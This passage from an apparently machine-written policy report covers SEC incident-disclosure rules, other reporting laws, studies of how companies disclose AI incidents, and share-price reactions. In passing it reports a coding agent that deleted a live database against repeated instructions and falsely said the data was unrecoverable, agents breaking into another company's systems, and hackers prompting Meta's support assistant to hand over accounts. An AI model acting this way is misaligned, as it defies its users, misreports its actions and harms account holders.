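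Deletion by an agent with valid permissions is harder to classify. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, and it wrongly reported that he couldn't get the data back. Replit apologized and announced stronger separation between test and live databases. Item 1.05 didn't apply because neither Replit nor Lemkin's business was a public company, but a public company could easily have the same accident.

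Deleting a live database affects its availability, and the company would own or use the database. But the agent had a working login and the database accepted its command, so a company that preferred not to report could argue that an authorized user had made a foolish mistake. The SEC's remark about accidents counts against this argument, because it suggests that the company's intentions matter more than what its software allowed. The remark is hedged, though, and the SEC's example involves people seeing data they shouldn't, rather than data being deleted. The definition is probably better read as including the deletion, since it protects availability as much as confidentiality.

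In practice, companies may not treat an accidental failure by an AI agent as a cybersecurity incident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. CrowdStrike disclosed it to investors under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which covers "other events," and stressed that it was not a cyberattack. Lawyers for a company whose agent wiped a database could follow that precedent.

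When an employee pastes secrets into an unapproved AI tool, it probably doesn't matter under the reporting rules whether the company officially "uses" the tool, because the secrets came from the company's own systems and the employee most likely sent them from a company computer. The information is also in some jeopardy even if the tool's provider never shows it to anyone. But whether the act was unauthorized depends partly on the company's policies. A company that bans such tools can hardly call the disclosure authorized, while one with no policy has a better argument that nothing unauthorized happened. The argument is stronger still if the company had allowed the tool, as Samsung's semiconductor division had shortly before its engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT in 2023. In most cases the company doesn't find out about the disclosure, so it never considers whether it was authorized.

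One supplier's agent can expose many companies at once. Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, had access to its customers' sales databases. In August 2025 attackers used stolen access tokens for Drift, which work like digital keys and let them copy data from hundreds of companies. The attack didn't depend on a mistake by the agent. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, all public companies, announced on their websites that they were among the victims.

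Such a theft is an incident for every affected customer, since the SEC holds that storing data on someone else's system doesn't make a breach immaterial. The SEC noted that the supplier, the customer, both or neither might have to report. Cases where neither has to are probably common. Salesloft was a private company, and each customer assesses only its own loss, so an attack that harms hundreds of companies can be immaterial to each of them.

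Customers may also know little about what happened. The rule generally doesn't require them to inquire beyond their usual channels of communication with the supplier, so a company that wants prompt news about a compromised agent has to require it in the contract. The rule doesn't prevent the victim of a material incident from telling its business partners more than it put in its 8-K. Some companies apparently believed that it did, a belief Gerding (2024) addressed in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents*.

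Finally, another company's agent may break in, as happened in 2026 when OpenAI's agents gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the victim, this is an ordinary cyber incident because nobody there authorized the access. It makes no difference whether a criminal directed the agent or the agent broke in while pursuing a harmless task.

On the natural reading of the definition, a company whose agent breaks into another company's systems has not had a cybersecurity incident. The break-in may have been "conducted through" its own systems, but it jeopardized the other company's. The company running the agent may still have to update its risk factors or disclose a lawsuit, and it could file voluntarily under Item 8.01. But only the victim, which had no say over the agent's permissions, faces the four-day deadline.

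### Failures outside the definition

Many of the mistakes that companies worry about most have little to do with confidentiality, integrity or availability. An insurer's AI agent may tell customers that their policies cover floods when they don't. A lender's agent may turn down qualified applicants from one ethnic group. In both cases the systems are running, the data is intact and no confidential information has been exposed.

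The refund agent's ordinary errors are also outside the definition. If accidents count as unauthorized, someone could argue that a wrong refund qualifies because it puts a false entry in the payment records and so damages their integrity. But the same logic would make a clerk's typing error a cybersecurity incident, and nothing in the SEC's release suggests that it meant to go that far. One commenter had asked the SEC to include any event that materially disrupts operations, whatever the cause, and the SEC kept the narrower wording.

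So the $20 million of invoices that an agent paid twice would not trigger Item 1.05, even at the company with $100 million of annual profit, where the loss is clearly material. If hackers had stolen the same sum by breaking into the payment system, the company would have had to report it within four business days of deciding that it was material. Investors might not learn of the agent's error until the next quarterly report, or the next semiannual one if the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal. Stock exchanges tell listed companies to release material news promptly, but US securities law does not generally require companies to publish every material fact as it arises.

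The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires companies with securities on EU markets to announce non-public, price-sensitive information as soon as possible, with limited exceptions. The requirement applies whether the information concerns a hack, a merger or an AI agent that fails to recognize bills it has already paid.

### Other duties to report

Several other laws require companies to report incidents that might involve agents. Their deadlines are often shorter than the SEC's, but the reports mostly go to regulators, who don't routinely publish them.

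| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the materiality decision | SEC and investors | Yes |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Not usually |
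| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Significant incident at an organization in an important sector | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Not usually |
| EU financial resilience law (DORA) | Major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and 24 hours after becoming aware | Financial regulator | Not usually |
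| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), once in force | Serious cyber incident at a covered organization | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) | No |
| US health privacy rule | Breach of unsecured health information | 60 days after discovery at the latest | The people affected and the health department, and the media for large breaches | Often |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days after becoming aware, less for the gravest cases | Market surveillance authority | Not usually |

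The GDPR covers more agent errors than its reputation as a data breach law might suggest, because it expressly includes accidental destruction, loss and alteration of personal data. If a European company's agent deleted customer records, the fact that the agent had a valid login would be a weak defence. Britain has kept nearly the same rules. Besides the 1,371 cyber incidents, its regulator received more than 3,200 reports of other kinds between July and September 2026, such as emails to the wrong recipient, according to Martin. These other reports made up 70% of the total, and an agent sending one customer's file to another would belong in this group. Spain's data protection regulator received a report of a breach involving an AI agent in September 2026.

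The GDPR deadline also starts running earlier than the SEC's. A company has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach, whereas the Item 1.05 deadline starts only after the company has had a reasonable time to decide whether the incident is material to investors. A European regulator could therefore be asking about an agent's error before the company has decided whether it must file with the SEC.

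CIRCIA is the US law closest to the European approach. Congress passed it in 2022, but the reporting duty depends on a rule from CISA, which published a proposal in 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026. Commenters on the SEC's rule argued that public filings would undermine a system that Congress meant to be confidential. The SEC replied that the two serve different purposes, since CIRCIA helps the government prepare for attacks while Item 1.05 informs investors. The confidentiality of CIRCIA reports is a drawback for anyone who hopes publicity will make companies careful with agents, but it may also make companies more willing to report candidly.

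Of these reporting rules, only Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was written for AI. The Act defines a "serious incident" to include a death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Biased decisions by a lender's agent could qualify, although they would never count as a cybersecurity incident in the United States. The duty to report falls mainly on the system's provider, and a company that uses the system must inform the provider. Article 73 depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, but European lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for most such systems.

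### Enforcement

The SEC was probably most active on cybersecurity disclosure in 2024, though its cases that year concerned incidents that predated the new rule. Several arose from the attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose network management product had thousands of business and government customers. Hackers linked to Russia hid malicious code in the product's updates, and the attack was discovered in December 2020.

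In October 2024 four technology companies that had used SolarWinds' Orion software settled charges that they had misled investors about how the attack on it affected them. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, and Check Point and Mimecast just under $1 million each. According to the SEC, Unisys, like Yahoo before it, had described the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya had disclosed that the hackers read a limited number of emails, but not that they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage. None of the four admitted or denied the findings. The penalty for Unisys was about 0.2% of its annual revenue, so any deterrent effect must have come mostly from the publicity and legal costs.

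The SEC's two Republican commissioners dissented and objected that the agency was second-guessing companies that were victims of a crime. Three months later, Republicans took control of the commission.

The SEC sued SolarWinds itself and the company's head of security in October 2023, and a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the claims in July 2024. One of the dismissed claims relied on a securities law that requires public companies to keep internal accounting controls, so that people can get access to the company's assets only as management has authorized. The SEC argued that this included controls over computer systems, but the judge held that the provision concerns financial accounting. If the judge had agreed with the SEC, it might have treated an agent with far too much access as a violation in itself, whatever the company had told investors.

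The surviving fraud claim concerned a security statement on SolarWinds' website, which described strong passwords and tight limits on access. According to the SEC, internal documents showed that the company knew it fell well short of this. A company that boasts about the limits on its AI agents could face a similar claim. But the SEC dropped the whole suit in November 2025 without having proved its case at trial, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

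The SEC has been less active since then. Debevoise predicted in early 2025 that enforcement might change under the new administration, and Intelligize's *Cybersecurity Risk Disclosures Rise as SEC Enforcement Recalibrates* describes the SEC's approach as more selective. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, by May 2026 the SEC had brought no enforcement action specifically over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing. The site called such a case probable in 2026 or 2027, but it relied partly on the precedent of the SolarWinds suit, which the SEC had dropped six months earlier.

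Companies also have little to fear from investors if they simply file late. Under the SEC's limited safe harbor for Item 1.05, failing to file on time does not by itself count as securities fraud under Rule 10b-5. A late filer keeps the right to sell new securities using a short registration form, because the SEC thought losing it would be "unduly severe". The safe harbor doesn't protect false statements, so a company that files a misleading report about its agent can be worse off in court than one that files nothing for a few weeks.

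## What company filings say about AI risks and AI failures

The disclosure rules leave each company to judge which of its AI risks and failures matter to investors. Most large US companies now list AI among their risks, but they very rarely tell investors about a particular AI failure, even one the press has already covered.

### The spread of AI warnings

The share of S&P 500 companies that warn about AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Most of the increase came in the first year, with the share reaching 58% in 2024, according to Conference Board figures cited in Fortune (2025). The first count for 2025 was only 72%, probably because it left out reports filed after mid-August. The Conference Board counts robotics and automation as AI, along with language models, so some of these warnings may be about factory equipment rather than anything like an agent that handles refunds.

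Between 2023 and 2025, the number of companies that warned about AI in their filings rose from 14 to 63 in finance, from 5 to 47 in health care, and from 8 to 48 in the industrial sector.

Companies cite reputational damage more often than any other AI risk, but much of this worry has little to do with AI causing harm. The Conference Board found 45 companies warning that their reputation could suffer if AI projects fell short of what they had promised or worked badly with existing systems, slightly more than the 42 that mentioned errors in front of customers. A company worried about disappointing results might choose its projects more carefully, or it might rush to deploy an agent to show results. Only six companies raised the group of legal questions most relevant to agents, which includes who is liable when an autonomous AI system causes harm.

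Boards have changed more slowly than the filings. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, according to The Conference Board. The share with disclosed cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%.

Large European companies also warn about AI much more than they did in 2023. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), which covers the S&P Europe 350, found that these companies most often warn that AI makes cyberattacks worse, whereas US companies most often cite reputational risk. European companies also write more about the documentation and controls that new rules will require. The report links the rise in European warnings partly to the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. If that is right, some of the pressure on European companies comes from a law written for AI, so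 they are a poor test of whether disclosure rules and fear of reputational damage are enough on their own to influence how companies use AI.

Smaller US companies warn about AI less often than those in the S&P 500. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 Form 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for words related to AI. They checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that weren't about AI. The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The 2024 figure covers roughly the same round of annual reports as the 72% for the S&P 500, so company size probably explains most of the gap.

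### How much a warning tells investors

A company can count as having disclosed AI risk even if it writes very little about it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found an average of 2.7 distinct sentences about AI risk per company in the 2024 filings. For comparison, Fortune 500 companies devote about 13 pages to risks of all kinds.

The researchers also found that 26% of all companies, or about three-fifths of those with a warning about AI, mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the section describing their business. Some may use AI in ways too minor to describe, and others may fear competitors or criminals who use it. The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies closely. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many warnings were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk.

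British annual reports follow the same pattern. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% of reports, or about one in ten of those that mentioned the risk, contained a warning that Jaworski classed as substantive. The exact share is uncertain because the models agreed only moderately with human readers about how to label passages. Just seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm.

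Companies also don't seem to add warnings because of their own failures. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied the filings of 328 companies that public databases connect to at least one AI incident. At the end of 2022, 13% of the companies with an annual report in force disclosed any harm from AI. Two years later, 46% did. The companies began to disclose a new type of AI risk 972 times, with 94% of these disclosures in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and more than a quarter in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% of the 972 followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous 12 months.

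Earlier research reviewed by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches, so the warnings carried some information. The association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, when companies began to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. The largest companies may already treat AI warnings the same way, since five out of six include one.

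### Warnings about agents

Warnings that mention agents specifically are newer than warnings about AI in general. The Conference Board's list of AI technologies named in large European companies' annual reports includes chatbots, coding assistants and industrial platforms, but not agents. The closest thing to agents is telecoms companies' plans for networks that monitor, decide and act with minimal human intervention.

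In its 10-K of 29 January 2026, which Allmendinger and colleagues reprint in part, Meta warned that its work on AI models, tools and applications exposed it to new risks, including "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". An investor could learn from this passage what kind of attack Meta was worried about, but not which agents Meta ran, what they could change or who checked their work.

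Less than three months later, on 17 April, hackers began exploiting an AI support assistant that Meta used to handle customer service and account recovery on Facebook and Instagram. They used simple text prompts to get the assistant to link existing Instagram accounts to email addresses they supplied. They took over the accounts of ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House, then posted pro-Iranian messages on some accounts and offered others for sale.

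Meta published its next quarterly report on 30 April, with a longer passage on security. It changed its January statement that its AI projects "may introduce" vulnerabilities to say that they "have introduced" them. It added AI agents to the employees, contractors and vendors whose errors could defeat its safeguards, and to the list of those whom outsiders might trick into revealing information. It also acknowledged that people who use agents could be at risk, as well as Meta.

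The security passage did not mention the Instagram attack. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that Meta expanded its warning about agents "without acknowledging that the risk had materialised". This may be slightly unfair, because the report came only 13 days after the attack began, and Meta may not yet have understood what had happened. After the Facebook ruling, a careful lawyer could also have changed "may" to "have" without any particular incident in mind. Still, a reader who compared the two passages would have learned that Meta was more worried about agents than before, but not that its assistant had been handing accounts to hackers.

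### Four incidents out of 307

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often a publicly known AI incident can be recognized in the company's later filings. They took the 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports. They could link 307 of these to a total of only 21 US-listed companies. For each linked incident, they searched the company's Forms 8-K, 10-Q and 10-K from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific passage they found.

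| Most specific passage in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Reports a resulting lawsuit or investigation, without clearly identifying the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Warns in general about the same technology or the same kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The upper bound is therefore seven incidents, or 2.3%. The three legal cases are uncertain because a second coder disagreed with the first about all of them. On review, Chincholikar and Chawla decided that one of the three, concerning General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver program, did identify the incident. The other two remain unsettled, so investors could have recognized between five and seven incidents from the filings.

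Even among the 278 general warnings, only 84 matched both the technology and the harm involved in the later incident. For example, a company might warn that its chatbots could give wrong answers and then have a chatbot leak private data.

The searches could have missed an oddly worded disclosure. To check, the researchers read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the seemingly undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures. Because the sample is small, the searches could still have missed disclosures for up to about 7% of the seemingly undisclosed incidents, or about 22. Even then, the filings would leave out roughly 90% of all the incidents.

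The two clearest cases involved large sums. Zillow, a US property website, reported a charge of about $304 million in a Form 8-K when it closed its business of buying and selling homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary, after Cruise suspended its operations. Of the other two incidents, one was also at Cruise, and GM described it in its annual report without giving a figure. The other appeared in Meta's filings as a named lawsuit.

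Zillow's case is probably the closest to a business agent failing, since the algorithm helped the company commit money repeatedly. But Zillow was closing a line of business and GM was restructuring one, so both had to explain large costs in their accounts. Investors would have heard about charges this large even if bad managers rather than algorithms had caused them.

Companies disclosed everyday AI mistakes less often. None of the sample's 57 errors by generative AI or 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content appeared in the filings in a recognizable form. Severe incidents were disclosed slightly more often than limited ones (2 of 42, against 4 of 215), but with so few disclosures the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also found no sign that disclosure became more common over time.

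### Half of 1,901 incidents without a matching warning

Allmendinger and colleagues asked the more lenient question of whether the company at least warned investors about that kind of harm. They combined the AI Incident Database with two other public collections, which gave them 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They used language models to sort the incidents, and passages from the companies' filings, into 24 types of risk. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with the models on both. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event for a company involved in it.

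Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent, Alphabet, had already warned that its AI could produce "harmful content", so the researchers counted this incident as disclosed. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not warn of this kind of harm before or after the event, so the researchers counted the incident as missed.

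By this measure, companies gave no matching warning before or after half of the incidents (950). In 845 cases (44.5%), the company had a matching warning both before and after the incident. In another 99 (5.2%), it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in the remaining seven, it had a warning beforehand and then dropped it.

Disclosure rates depended heavily on who suffered the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information, security flaws and crashes by driver-assistance systems. They did so for 2% of "social system harms", which cover damage to the news and information people rely on, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power.

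A gap like this could arise by accident if companies warned about some risks more than others. To test that, the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance about 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data. The gap also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned in advance about 66% of its system failures but none of its social system harms.

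Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose the harms that can cost them money. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy breach can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, but nobody in particular can sue over a decline in independent news. The wording of the warnings fits this explanation. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the category for AI safety and system failures, the matching passages named only the company as a victim. But the researchers could observe only what companies disclosed, so they can't rule out that companies also left out some expensive harms. They see the gap in disclosure as a reason to adopt double materiality.

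#### Companies that only use AI

Most companies that use AI agents rent them or build them on somebody else's model, so it matters whether a company supplies an AI system (a provider) or puts it to use (a deployer). Companies had warned about the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they were only the provider, 38% where they were both, and 24% where they were only the deployer.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may be relying on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings can leave out problems specific to AI, such as a provider changing a model without telling its customers. Amazon, which both provides and deploys AI, had a matching warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents. In one incident without a matching warning, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in December 2018, injuring workers. A single accident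 of this sort is unlikely to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon, which may explain the lack of warnings better than Amazon's role as both provider and deployer does.

#### What companies change afterwards

Companies rarely rewrite a risk warning to reflect an AI incident. Of the 845 incidents with a matching warning in filings before and after, 45% were followed by no change to the warning, and 44% by edits that added nothing about the risk. In 8% of cases the company said more about the type of risk, and in under 3% it revised the warning to name the product, technology or harm involved. Across all 1,901 incidents, companies reported the incident itself only 33 times (1.7%).

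Snap, the company behind Snapchat, named no harm from AI in its February 2023 annual report. In August, its chatbot, My AI, posted an unintelligible image to users' feeds, which Snap blamed on a glitch. Snap's October report disclosed that Britain's privacy regulator was investigating My AI and warned that harmful or misleading output could damage the company's reputation. The new passage probably had more to do with the preliminary enforcement notice the regulator had issued that month than with the image.

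#### The improvement since 2022

The share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Among system failures, the share fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. This is a large improvement, and anyone who quotes the overall figure of 50% should mention it.

But much of the improvement comes from the general warnings that companies added after ChatGPT's release. Allmendinger and colleagues reread the passages matched to 94 of the incidents to see how well they described what had gone wrong. One coder judged 46 to be specific to the kind of system involved, 43 to be general and five to be mismatches. More than half of the specific ones came from Tesla, which tells investors that its vehicles have been in accidents and that it expects more, including fatal ones. A typical general warning, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed,"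 can match many future incidents, including kinds the company has not foreseen.

Social system harms barely shared in the improvement. Companies have missed 96% of them since the start of 2024, compared with 99% before.

### Why the two studies' figures differ

One study found that about 98% of incidents were undisclosed and the other found 50%, mainly because the researchers counted different things as disclosure. Suppose the retailer warns in its 10-K that its AI systems "may make errors", and the refund agent then sends $20 million to the wrong accounts. Newspapers report the mistake, and the retailer repeats the same sentence in its next filing. Allmendinger and colleagues would probably count the incident as disclosed, because the retailer warned of that kind of failure. Chincholikar and Chawla would count it as undisclosed, because nobody could tell from the filing that it had happened.

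| | Chincholikar and Chawla | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they looked for | The incident itself, or a legal case arising from it | A warning about the same type of risk, or a report of the incident |
| Filings compared | The 12 months after the incident | The filings in force before it, and the next one after it |
| Incidents | 307 | 1,901 |
| Undisclosed | 97.7% | 50% |
| Company identified or reported the incident | 1.3% | 1.7% |

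The studies nearly agree in the last row, which compares their most similar measures. This row also matters more for the claim that disclosure governs companies' use of agents. A manager who approves an agent has little reason to fear a risk statement that is already in the 10-K. The manager would have to fear that a specific failure will become public under the company's name, and at these rates the company's own filings will almost never disclose one.

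The studies seem to conflict over whether developers or deployers of AI are more open. Chincholikar and Chawla found that filings identified 2 of the 14 incidents in which a company had only used the AI system, and none of the 58 in which it had only developed it. Deployers therefore looked more open than developers, the reverse of what Allmendinger and colleagues found. Both results could be right, because a company that sells AI has good reason to warn about its product in general, while a failure at a company that uses AI can directly affect that company's accounts. But 14 incidents are too few to support a firm conclusion, and reclassifying either of the two disclosed cases would make the difference statistically insignificant.

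Neither study shows that a company broke the law, because the incidents may have been immaterial. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search earnings calls, company websites or press releases outside the SEC's system, so the companies may have told investors about some of these incidents there.

### What companies announce in Form 8-K

An investor who wants prompt news of a failed agent would look to Form 8-K. For *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned business matters, such as licensing a model, buying computing power, forming a partnership or reporting financial results, and few mentioned safety problems.

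A language model rated the tone of most of these filings, 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. The negative ones are not necessarily about AI failures, since a report of falling sales would also sound negative. *Quality over Quantity* (2025), an earlier Social Science Research Council post about the same data, cautioned that the team had not yet done a full textual analysis. But Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result by reading the text. Of the 9,974 passages about AI they found in 8-Ks and the equivalent form for foreign companies, only 231 disclosed a type of AI risk.

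Companies most often used Item 8.01, the voluntary category. Strauss and colleagues, who want a dedicated form item for AI incidents, think this shows that companies don't know where to report AI news. A simpler explanation is that Item 8.01 lets companies report good news that no other item requires them to disclose, while leaving out bad news of the same kind.

The largest technology companies rarely file 8-Ks about AI. In almost three years, Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9. Chincholikar and Chawla linked 86 AI incidents to Alphabet, though over a longer period.

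### Failures the databases don't contain

Both incident studies start with events that somebody outside the company noticed, usually a journalist, and then look for them in company filings. The refund agent's 7,300 mistakes a year would not appear in either study unless a customer or reporter publicized them. The studies also miss any failure that a company volunteered when nobody else knew about it.

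Most of the recorded incidents involve a few famous companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla studied, while McDonald's accounts for four and UnitedHealth for three. In the larger study, five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. That study excluded private companies, so it left out OpenAI, which the databases connect to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

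Most of the incidents also involve older or different kinds of AI, including driver assistance, facial recognition, content recommendation and chatbots. The databases contain few incidents involving agents that move money or change records inside banks, insurers or retailers.

It's hard to say whether ordinary companies disclose more or less than these figures suggest. Little-publicized failures probably reach filings less often than famous ones, since no outsider is asking about them, but the same accident is more likely to be material at a mid-sized company. When Chincholikar and Chawla removed the five companies with the most incidents, the undisclosed share fell from 97.7% to 92.5%, which is consistent with ordinary companies disclosing more. However, only 53 incidents remained, and the four disclosed ones all came from Zillow and General Motors.

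## How investors and customers react to AI failures and AI announcements

Company filings almost never identify a particular AI failure, but the public hears about some failures anyway, from journalists, court cases or the people harmed. That publicity can restrain a company only if it harms the company, for example by lowering its share price or driving away customers. Researchers have measured such losses from data breaches for two decades, and from AI for a few years. Most of the losses they have found are small, and companies have to weigh them against investors' fear of falling behind on AI.

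### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the company. Researchers use event studies to try to remove those movements. They use past prices to estimate how strongly a company's shares usually move with the market, then predict the return the shares would have had on the days around a piece of news without it. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

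Suppose the retailer's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and a newspaper reports that the company's refund agent has been sending customers' addresses to strangers.

| Day | Market | Predicted return (1.2 × market) | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Day of the story | -0.5% | -0.6% | -2.6% | -2.0% |
| After the story | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.6% | +0.4% |
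| Total | | | | -1.5% |

The total is the cumulative abnormal return. If the retailer is worth $10 billion, the story cost its shareholders about $150 million. The share price fell by less than 0.4% over the three days because a rising market offset most of the loss.

The weakness of the method is noise. If the retailer's shares typically move 2% a day without any scandal, they will typically move about 3.5% over three days (2% times the square root of three). A fall of 1.5% at one company could therefore easily be chance. Averaging over 167 unrelated incidents would reduce the noise to about 0.3%, so a researcher with enough incidents can detect an average effect that would be too small to detect in any single case.

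### Data breaches

Data breaches are the best-studied failures that resemble those an AI agent might cause. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined 167 cyber incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies' shares lost an average of 0.7% to 0.9%, depending on the method, over the three days around the news.

Earlier researchers found falls of about this size to be statistically significant. Maréchal and colleagues show that the significance disappears after two corrections. Cyber incidents tend to hit similar companies, whose shares move together, so 167 of them provide less information than 167 unrelated events would. Prices also swing more than usual around such news, so a large average fall is more likely to occur by chance. The average loss may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than earlier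 studies suggest.

The effect on share prices depends on the type of incident. Data breaches cost companies about 1.3% of their value. The average loss was $1.9 billion per breach, but the median was $105 million, because a few of the companies were very large. Ransomware, which locks a company out of its systems until it pays, had no detectable effect on share prices. The abstract also reports a 5.2% loss for health companies, but that figure is not statistically significant in the underlying regression.

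This suggests that investors would react more to an agent leaking customer records than to one deleting a database or issuing a batch of wrong refunds. Even leaks may matter less to investors in Europe. Ford (2023), a doctoral thesis, found only weak evidence that 45 breach announcements hurt British and European share prices. But shares fell by about 1% over three days around 25 announcements of fines for breaking data protection law, so investors there may be waiting for a regulator to set a fine before they react.

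#### Item 1.05 filings

Breaches that companies themselves call material should have larger effects. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) looked at 54 Item 1.05 filings made by 36 companies up to November 2025. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost an average of 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%.

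These numbers need some care because Block used raw price changes instead of abnormal returns, so a bad week for the whole market counts as a reaction to the filing. He also sorted the companies by their current market value, so some may be in the small group because the attack lowered their value. Fifteen of the companies appear two or three times, and he treats each filing as a separate incident. Several of these filings are probably amendments about an attack the company had already disclosed, so investors already knew the main facts.

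Still, the gap between small and large companies is wide, as expected, since the same loss is a bigger share of a small company's profit. If Item 1.05 filings frighten any managers into restricting agents, those managers are probably at smaller companies, which also tend to use agents less.

#### Whether the loss lasts

Measuring share prices over a three-day window can miss a slow decline. *The sustained negative impacts of cyber incidents on shareholder value* (Mishra, 2026) reports a study by ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate of 176 incidents between 2022 and 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people. The companies' shares trailed the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, by 0.8% after 51 trading days, 2.6% after 101 and 4.9% after 251 (about a year).

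ISS-Corporate sells a cyber risk score, and the study simply compares companies with the index rather than matching each one with a similar company that had no incident, so other differences could explain the gap. The price data end in December 2024, so the one-year figure can include only incidents from 2022 and 2023. The loss was also not always permanent, since the gap among health companies reached 8.3% after 205 days but had shrunk to 2.1% by day 299. An earlier study that Maréchal and colleagues review found a loss of 3.5% over the year after a breach, so a lasting loss of a few percent is plausible but far from certain.

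Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what an incident ends up costing. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) compares US public companies hit by 338 incidents with similar companies in the same industry over four quarters. The attacked companies had higher costs and lower earnings throughout. After a data breach, they tended to borrow more and spend the money on repairs and upgrades. Ransomware disrupted operations and cut earnings but did not lead to similar borrowing. An incident can therefore be expensive even when the share price hardly moves. Mutallimov and colleagues also report that the companies' written disclosures revealed little of this cost.

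Some customers leave after a breach, but the evidence is mixed. One study reviewed by Maréchal and colleagues found that banks lost deposits and other companies lost a large amount of sales. Of the studies Mutallimov and colleagues review, one found no significant effect on sales or market share, and another found harm to revenue but not to profit. The effect probably depends on how easily customers can switch, since a bank customer can move savings in an afternoon, while a hospital patient or a user of business software has fewer options.

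### AI incidents

Studies of AI incidents are fewer, and their findings are less settled. Allmendinger and colleagues report that *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

There are several possible reasons. Investors who have read a warning may be less surprised by an incident. They may instead have marked the shares down when the warning first appeared, in which case the company took the loss early rather than avoiding it. Companies that warn about AI may also be the large technology companies for which any one incident matters least. But if the warning itself reduces the loss, a company could protect its share price by adding a sentence to its 10-K instead of restricting its agents.

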